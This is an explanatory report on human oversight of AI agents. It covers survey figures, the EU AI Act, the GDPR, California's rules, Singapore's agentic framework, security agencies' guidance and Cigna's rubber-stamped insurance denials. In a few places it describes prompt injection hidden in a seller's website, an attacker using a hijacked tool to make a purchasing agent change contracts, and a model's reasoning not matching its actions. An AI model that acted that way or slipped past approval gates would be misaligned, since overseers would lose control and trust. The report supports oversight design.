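| Survey | What the respondents reported | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, global | Agents may make or approve material decisions | 41% | Permission |
| Plumb, for VentureBeat | Some live changes need no human review, now or within a year | 56% | Permission, partly planned |
| Pogorelec, on Vanson Bourne's survey | AI acts without routine review or without approval | 54–59% | Permission |
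| EY, US | Governance rules not adapted to agents | 49% | Policy |
| GRC Report, on Deloitte's survey | A mature governance model for agents | 21% | Policy and controls |
| Stack Overflow | Rarely or never let agents work alone | 63% | Practice |
| EY, US | Some systems run without real-time human involvement | 85% | Practice |
| EY, global | People who can intervene check most or all agents | 62% | Practice |
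| Salivio, on Stack Overflow's survey | Agents cannot make unapproved system changes | 60% | Controls, if software enforces them |
| EY, global | Monitoring, detection and reversal for most or all agents | 6% | Controls |

Suppose the refund shop adds two more agents. One answers delivery questions day and night, and the other corrects spelling on the shop's website. A clerk still approves large refunds, and a colleague reads a sample of the delivery answers each morning. Spelling corrections go live once they pass an automated test.

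People check most of the shop's agents, which puts the shop among EY's 62%. They do not check all of them, and only 23% of organisations told EY that they do so consistently. Nobody watches the delivery agent at three in the morning, so the shop is also among the 85% in EY's US poll. The spelling agent changes the live website without review, so VentureBeat would count the shop among its 56%. If nobody has written down how to recover a wrong refund, the shop fails EY's standard regardless of what the clerk does.

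EY reported in *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments lacked formal approval or oversight. "Oversight" here concerns whether the company authorised the project rather than whether anyone checks the agent's actions. A company could approve a refund agent and never look at the refunds it issues.

### Evidence beyond executives' answers

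Like KPMG's figures, all these results are based on what respondents said, and in EY's survey the answers differed by role. Only 46% of chief executives said their organisation could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67% of other top executives. The other executives may know the systems better, or they may be more inclined to vouch for systems they run. EY did not test any off-switches, so its survey can't show which explanation is right.

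People whose job is to check such systems seem less sure. ISACA, a professional association that trains and certifies auditors, polled more than 3,400 auditors and specialists in security, privacy and governance, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, according to Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026). Some of them may not be responsible for halting anything, and the question covered AI in general rather than agents specifically. Still, the result contrasts with EY's survey, in which 65% of leaders said they could stop an agent at once.

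A survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton came closer to the subject of audits. In *The AI proof gap* (2026), 78% of 950 US business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The Intelligibberish headline wrongly presents this prediction as 78% who would fail.

Most of the pollsters also have a commercial interest in the results. EY, Deloitte, McKinsey and Grant Thornton advise companies on AI, as does Avanade, the consultancy whose chief executive commented on Vanson Bourne's results. SAS sells AI software, and ISACA's courses are worth more if companies need more auditors. VentureBeat markets its research to the technology industry, and Stack Overflow sells companies a collection of answers written and checked by people. These interests favour different results, but few of the pollsters would gain from finding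 that companies already have their agents under control.

Software logs would be better evidence than survey answers. They can show whether a person approved each action that an agent had to hold, how long the decision took and how often people refused. None of these surveys includes such data, although Anthropic has usage records of this general kind for Claude Code. Many companies might struggle to produce their own, since only 26% of the organisations in EY's survey met its condition on monitoring and logs.

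## Laws that require human oversight: the EU AI Act, the GDPR and California's privacy rules

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI systems in general, will require companies to keep logs and have a person ready to step in when they use systems the law classes as high-risk. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and will not apply to an agent built only to book flights or pay refunds.

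The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts the use of machines alone to make important decisions about people. California's rules on automated decision-making give people certain rights over such decisions, and businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Neither law requires every company to put a person in the loop, but under both, a company's obligations depend on whether its human reviewer actually reviews the decisions.

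### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood in July 2026, has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A second AI that checks the first may be useful, but it cannot meet this requirement because it isn't a natural person.

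Under paragraph 2 of Article 14, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph does not list a company's own financial losses, so Article 14 was not written to prevent an agent from overpaying a supplier by €50,000, even though that would be a serious problem for the agent's owner.

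Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring agent might build a screen that shows each CV beside the agent's score, and tell employers to have a recruiter read the rejected applications before any letters go out.

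Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

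Stopping an agent takes more planning than stopping a factory machine. If someone stops an agent after it has charged a customer's card but before it has recorded the order, the customer has paid but has no order. The provider of a high-risk agent therefore has to plan for half-finished work, perhaps by having the agent complete or undo the current step before it stops.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

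### Why the Act does not require approval of every action

The two-person check is the only approval gate in Article 14, and lawmakers did not extend it to other high-risk systems.

Paragraph 4 instead gives overseers powers that they may never use. Someone who can override an output need not approve it first, and the power to "reverse" an output makes most sense if it may already have taken effect. A high-risk agent could therefore work on its own and still comply if a person is watching and can intervene. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act usually accepts a switch, which lets a person intervene, and doesn't require a gate, which would hold each output until a person approves it.

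There is a good argument that some actions need human approval first anyway, because oversight has to be effective and a stop button is no use against an action that takes a second and cannot be undone. Suppose an agent for a gas network can cut off a district's supply in winter. If it does so by mistake, a supervisor who finds out afterwards can restore the gas, but homes will already have gone cold. It is hard to see how the provider could call that oversight effective without an approval step or a firm limit on what the agent may do.

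Waiting for a person's approval can also cause harm. The Act lists systems that dispatch ambulances as high-risk, and requiring a person to confirm every dispatch could delay correct dispatches as well as mistaken ones. This is presumably why paragraph 3 requires oversight to fit the risks and the context instead of prescribing one arrangement. As a result, a provider cannot tell from the article alone which of its agent's actions should wait for a person.

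### What the deployer must do

The provider can supply a clear screen and a working stop button, but only the deployer can choose who uses them. *Article 26*, the European Commission's copy of the article on deployers' duties, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These conditions are close to those Sterz and colleagues set for effective overseers, but the article does not mention motivation.

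The same article requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Otherwise, deployers may organise the oversight as they like, and Article 26 does not set a number of reviewers, a time per case or a share of outputs to check.

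An employer can't meet the staffing duty just by adding "AI oversight" to somebody's job title. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Even if the chart shows who has the authority to reject an agent's output, that person may not know how the agent scores candidates or have time to challenge its scores.

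### When the duties apply

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The Act was originally due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date only days beforehand. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

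The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, which matters a good deal because the Act itself uses only general terms such as "effectively" and "proportionate". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for human oversight.

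The start date will not apply to every system either. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before that date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly, and later copies of the same version are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could buy a hiring agent in 2028 that lacks proper oversight controls, provided the same version was lawfully on sale before December 2027. The exemption may not last long for agents, because providers keep replacing the underlying models, and a new model may well count as a significant change.

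The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety-critical part of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, unless an exception applies. Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

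Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for 10 jobs. An agent reads the CVs, scores each candidate from 0 to 100, invites the 40 highest scorers to an interview and drafts rejections for the other 360. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the agent is high-risk by default.

Having a recruiter approve every rejection would not change the system's classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a main input to their decisions. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a provider cannot use that oversight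 to argue that its system isn't high-risk.

Article 6 has four exceptions, for systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

An agent that only converted the CVs to one format, or sorted degrees into standard categories, could qualify for an exception. The agent that scores candidates does not, because its scores influence who gets an interview. It probably also profiles candidates, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance at work. Article 6 allows no exception for listed systems that profile people.

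The provider also could not avoid the rules by splitting the work among three agents, one to extract work histories, one to compare them with the job description and one to draw up the shortlist. The European Commission would assess them as one system, and the draft explicitly extends this principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions. This is sensible because a provider could otherwise divide almost any decision into steps that look harmless.

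Before any of the duties apply, the employer should also check whether it is only a deployer. If it uses a general office assistant that was not high-risk to screen job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose and can become subject to the provider's duties. It would then be responsible for designing the oversight as well as staffing it. A paragraph of instructions can be enough to make this change, so some employers may become providers without noticing.

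### An agent that books travel

A second agent books business trips. It compares flights, charges the company's card and reserves hotels, and it can spend €3,000 on a nonrefundable ticket.

Annex III does not list travel booking, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. The agent is therefore not high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it even if they were already in force. The same is true of the refund agent. Classification under the Act does not depend on the size of a payment or whether it can be undone. OpenAI advises considering both when rating an agent's tools, which would flag large or irreversible payments.

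Whether a system counts as high-risk could depend on how its provider sells it. The European Commission's draft would treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the system ranking job candidates. The provider of a general office agent would then have to build in oversight for hiring, even if most customers only used the agent to book flights, or limit the uses it sells the agent for. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

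The travel company can still require approval above €1,000, and probably should. Non-binding guidance, such as Singapore's on human checkpoints, offers more specific advice for agents like this one.

### Decisions without a person: the GDPR and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the employer using the hiring agent cannot wait until December 2027. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The article almost certainly covers the 360 rejections if the agent sends them by itself, but it would rarely cover a hotel booking.

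There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A human therefore gets involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even where a human could have made the decision.

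Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", so having a recruiter press "reject all" would not be enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

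The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

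SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated but argued that it had not made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left the applicant without an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

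The same reasoning could apply to a recruitment firm that sells an agent's scores. If employers interview almost nobody who scores below 70, the firm may be making automated decisions about candidates, even though a manager at each employer signs the letters. The court did not specify how strongly a customer must rely on a score, but a manager who often interviews low scorers would be in a better position than one who never does. It is less clear what the ruling adds when one employer both runs the agent and makes the decision. In that case, the guidelines' test of whether the reviewer has any real influence is more useful.

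### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of the three. Its rules, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person to count as involved, that person must:

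- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. A senior manager who can overturn any rejection but never opens the CVs fails the condition on analysis, and a junior recruiter who studies every file but must follow the ranking fails the one on authority.

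The duties apply when a business uses such technology for a significant decision, meaning one about lending or other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and let them opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer, who must meet much the same conditions. These rules don't cover the travel agent either.

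Employers can also refuse to offer an opt-out from automated hiring if they use the technology solely to assess whether candidates can do the job, and if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. In California, an employer that meets those conditions can therefore reject all 360 applicants without any person reading their files, as long as it gives them notice and answers their requests for an explanation.

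### Who must act, when and with what authority

The three laws differ most in the legal effect of human review. Real review by a person takes a decision outside the GDPR's and California's provisions on automated decisions, but it doesn't change a system's high-risk classification under the AI Act.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider designs for oversight; the deployer assigns people | The organisation that makes the decision, which may be the one that calculates a score | The business that uses the technology |
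| When a person acts | While the system is in use; before any action only for remote biometric identification | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Before the decision, or on appeal |
| What the person must know | The system's abilities and limits, its output and the risk of automation bias | All the relevant data, according to the guidelines | How to interpret the output, and other relevant information |
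| What the person may do | Override, reverse or stop | Change the decision, according to the guidelines | Make or change the decision |
| Position in December 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Applies | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

The difference affects companies' incentives. A California employer can avoid having to provide notices, opt-outs and explanations by using a real reviewer, or by passing off a nominal one as real. Article 22 of the GDPR gives EU employers the same incentives, but the AI Act will weaken them because employers will have to arrange oversight of a hiring agent whatever their recruiters do.

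Suppose the recruiter has two hours to approve or reject the agent's 400 recommendations, or 18 seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to read a CV. In California, this recruiter would very probably not count as involved, and in the EU the rejections would probably count as solely automated. From December 2027, the employer would also struggle to show that it had given the recruiter the "necessary support". None of the three laws sets a minimum review time.

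### Whether overseers can do what the laws ask

Critics of such laws doubt that more time or training would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that a failed safeguard can be worse than none, because an agency may adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the system fails.

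Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but people who are aware of the bias can still be affected by it, and an authority would find it hard to prove that a recruiter was unaware. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can add a warning to the screen but can't stop an employer from giving the recruiter 400 cases to review in two hours.

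These laws require companies to do more than appoint an overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, so a high-risk agent that nobody could oversee does not comply, however hard the overseer tries. Article 26 can help on the deployer's side, because the "necessary support" it requires for overseers can reasonably include time and a manageable workload. California and the EU's data protection authorities likewise look at what the reviewer does, so a job title is not enough under either test.

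The reply is convincing as a reading of the law, but it does not answer Green's evidence, because a duty to make oversight effective only helps if someone can tell when it is ineffective. An inspector can easily check that the recruiter attended a course and has a reject button. To find out whether the recruiter notices bad recommendations, the employer would have to add known errors to the queue and count how many the recruiter approves. None of these provisions expressly requires that test, and a company that runs it voluntarily may produce evidence against itself.

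## Singapore's guidance on human checkpoints for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, is written specifically for AI agents. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it gives general criteria for which actions should wait for a person. The framework is voluntary and applies to any agent an organisation deploys, including one that only books travel or pays refunds. Singapore's digital minister announced the first version in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The latest known version, 1.5, followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

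IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore advises organisations first to restrict what an agent can do, and then to choose a limited number of points where a person must approve its actions.

### Limits set beforehand

An organisation should first decide whether the job suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. IMDA separates the harm a mistake could do from its likelihood. The harm depends on factors such as which data the agent can read or change and whether anyone can undo its actions. Mistakes are more likely when the agent plans its own work, when the task is complex, or when the agent reads outside material that may contain prompt injections.

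The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, a principle called least privilege. For example, a coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need to search the web. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that logs show which agent acted and who is responsible for it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A junior buyer who isn't allowed to see payroll records then can't get them by asking an agent.

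IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over limits written in the agent's instructions. An organisation also needs a way to take a faulty agent offline.

### Who answers for the agent

The organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for it, even if another company built it. IMDA advises deployers to settle duties such as security and data protection in their contracts with suppliers. If a supplier can't provide logs of what its agent does, the deployer should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

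IMDA suggests that, within an organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, and security teams look for weaknesses. Employees who use the agents should follow the rules and report faults. They also need training, including enough practice to do the work themselves if the agent fails. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and which person to contact if something goes wrong.

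With so many people involved, a bad payment could easily be nobody's responsibility. The consulting firm PwC describes one remedy in a case study for the framework. At its Singapore office, agents draft reports, and one role, the "use case owner", is responsible for ensuring suitable human oversight. Specialists still check each draft before anyone relies on it.

### Criteria for a checkpoint

IMDA suggests four kinds of action that could require a person's approval:

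- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing something that could create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions the user wants to check**, such as purchases above an amount the user has chosen.

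An organisation can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions before the agent starts work. Unusual behaviour is harder to catch, because the software needs a baseline of normal behaviour and must detect a departure from it before the action takes effect. Users can add limits to the organisation's, so a cautious employee can ask to review more actions.

### One purchasing agent, four actions

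Suppose the online shop gives a new agent the job of buying packing boxes. The table applies IMDA's first two criteria to four things the agent might do.

| Action | High stakes? | Irreversible? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | No | No | Not needed |
| Drafting an order | No | Not until the agent sends it | Before sending |
| Paying a known supplier | Depends on the amount | Usually | Needed, unless a person has approved the order and strict limits |
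| Changing a supplier's bank details | Yes | The change can be undone, but later payments may not be | Always, if the agent may do it at all |

Comparing prices only requires the agent to read web pages. A clerk who approved every page it opened would waste her time and probably miss an attack hidden in a seller's website. It is safer to limit the damage the agent can do after reading such an attack. If it tried to open the payroll database while looking for boxes, that would count as unusual behaviour and should trigger a check.

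A draft order for 500 boxes does not commit the shop to anything, and the clerk can delete it. Sending the order may create a contract, which IMDA gives as an example of something hard to reverse. The approval gate therefore belongs on the tool that sends orders, where the clerk can see the supplier, quantity and price together. If the shop normally buys 500 boxes and the draft is for 5,000, the screen should highlight the difference.

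The guidance is less clear about payments. IMDA lists them as irreversible without giving a minimum amount, so on a strict reading the clerk must approve every invoice. But one possible level of human involvement it describes is an agent that asks only about payments above a set amount.

One of IMDA's case studies suggests another solution. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources approves the employee records the agent may use, the expense rules and a cap on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so the head of human resources does not have to approve each salary.

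The shop could let its agent pay an invoice if it matches an order the clerk approved, the money goes to the account on file and the month's total stays under a cap. Every other payment would wait for approval. This seems consistent with IMDA's advice, because a person has already agreed to the purchase and its price. The cap also stops the agent from avoiding a limit by splitting one large payment into several small ones.

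The clerk can reverse a change to a supplier's bank details more easily than a payment, but a fraudster who poses as the supplier and gets the number changed will receive every later payment. Each of those payments would go to a known supplier at the account on file, so the relaxed rule for payments is safe only if the rule for bank details is strict. The clerk should approve every change, ideally after calling the supplier on a number the shop already had. However, an agent that buys boxes hardly needs the power to change bank details, and under least privilege the shop would not grant it.

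### Requests people can understand

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs or raw data. For the bank details, the clerk's screen could read: "Change Harbour Packaging's account from one ending 4412 to one ending 9075. Requested today by email from a new address. Invoices for $8,200 are due on Friday." That is about all she needs to see that she should phone to check the change.

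A yes or no is enough for some requests, but a reviewer checking an agent's plan may need to edit it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects the action. Requiring a reason for both decisions is sensible, because rejecting then takes no more work than approving.

IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, which is another reason to take the account numbers and the sender's address from the shop's own records. IMDA also suggests showing the agent's confidence score, but a high score on a wrong request could give the clerk another reason to accept it.

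### Reviewers who stop paying attention

In the January version, IMDA advised organisations to train reviewers and audit human oversight regularly, but did not explain what to measure. In version 1.5, it recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take to decide, and which reviewers' decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and very quick decisions may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

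The rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the clerk sees 200 requests a month and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject two a month on average, but none in about 13% of months (0.99²⁰⁰). A clerk who approves everything would have the same rejection rate in those months. Response times are a little more informative, because two seconds is too short to check a change of bank details, however good the agent is.

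Under version 1.5, the software should also deny an agent's action by default if no reviewer can be reached or if the organisation has no approval policy for that action.

### Stricter advice from security agencies

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took a stricter line in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the shop's agent could compare prices and draft orders, but it probably shouldn't pay suppliers.

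The agencies also tell organisations to prevent agents from taking any high-impact action without a person's prior approval. Because the agencies advise restricting agents to low-risk work, this requirement is a second barrier if an agent drifts beyond its original task. IMDA is more flexible and lists what checkpoints "can include".

The agencies also say explicitly that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agent should still stop and ask when it is uncertain, so it can add a case to the clerk's queue but can't exempt one. IMDA implies much the same by asking organisations to define the checkpoints.

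One of the agencies' scenarios shows why approval gates also depend on an agent's permissions. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. An approval gate on one payment tool would still leave the attacker other ways to act through the agent.

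IMDA's advice on inattentive reviewers is more useful than the agencies'. The agencies recommend testing whether an agent can get around human review, but they don't suggest measuring how often reviewers refuse or how quickly they decide.

### What voluntary status means

IMDA's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If the shop's agent leaks customers' data, the shop is accountable whether or not it followed the framework.

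The framework also leaves most of the difficult choices to each organisation, including how much remaining risk to tolerate. IMDA doesn't set a payment threshold, a minimum review time or an acceptable rejection rate. Two companies could follow the advice, with one checking every invoice and the other only those above $10,000.

*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that Singapore's government told parliament in October that existing rules cover agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them. The financial regulator plans to consult banks and other firms in 2027 on whether they need more guidance for agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the government also released a starter kit in October for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access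 and the decisions they make.

### Evidence of use

Version 1.5 of the framework includes 15 case studies from companies and government bodies. They show that these organisations work in the ways IMDA recommends, but they don't show that the framework caused this. For example, GovTech, the government's technology agency, began introducing coding agents in stages in October 2025, three months before the framework existed.

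The most detailed example of choosing checkpoints comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software and uses its own agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

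The scores still depend on judgment. Dayos treats requests for access as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access doesn't recover files they have already copied.

Dayos reports that the agent saves $121,000 a year in software licences, but gives no figure for the mistakes its engineers or auditors catch. None of the 15 case studies reports how often reviewers reject an agent's actions, although IMDA recommends that organisations track this rate.

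## Doctors who sign insurance denials

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal Cigna records. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputes the average and says its doctors do review these claims.

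The software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is a rule-based system, not an AI agent. It compares codes with a fixed list and can't plan, choose tools or change its approach. The case is still relevant to agents because Cigna's denials needed a doctor's approval, and some companies similarly require a person to approve an agent's actions. That person may also be signing without deciding anything.

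### From a bill to a denial letter

PxDx handles a claim in five steps:

1. A patient has a test, and the doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. The software checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts that diagnosis as a reason for that procedure. For vitamin D tests, more than 200 diagnosis codes qualify.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
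4. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, for an electronic signature on the denial.
5. The patient receives a letter signed by the medical director. The doctor's office can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code, or the patient can appeal.

Cigna says in a fact sheet that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. The check comes after treatment, so it affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care. In July 2023, Cigna (2023) also said that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the doctors' role doesn't depend on what Cigna calls the software.

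Accounts of the fourth step conflict. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said a PxDx denial "is not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where both sides of a lawsuit summarise their case, Cigna's lawyers say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it.

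Even by Cigna's account, the doctor sees little beyond what the software has already used. She can confirm that the codes don't match, but she can't tell from them whether the patient had a good reason for the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency, as his doctor had suspected. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although patients usually need a test to find out that they have one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and sided with him, and Cigna paid.

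### Checking the 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which at that pace would take about 40 hours, or an hour per working day, so the figures are plausible. The former doctor's 50 denials in ten seconds would be faster still. Nobody could open and read a patient's file at either speed. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said the company expected doctors to review cases in as little as four minutes, according to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2024). At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one doctor's full-time work.

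The counts come from an internal spreadsheet that the reporters saw, and former Cigna doctors said the counts represent denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. In the scheduling report, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second average inaccurate but give no other figure.

The savings depended on the speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which usually involves both a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Muney said that for cheap tests, Cigna had found it less expensive to pay the claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost. If the law had forced Cigna to review each of these claims properly, the company would probably have gone back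 to paying them.

### What the court has decided

Cigna members sued the company in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), seeking to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. The most important ruling so far is the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The ruling includes the 1.2 seconds as an allegation and makes no finding on whether it is accurate.

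According to the plaintiffs, the members' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge held that Cigna could not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

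The judge's one important finding of fact favored Cigna. A Cigna medical officer swore that three of the six plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some of the plaintiffs proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law.

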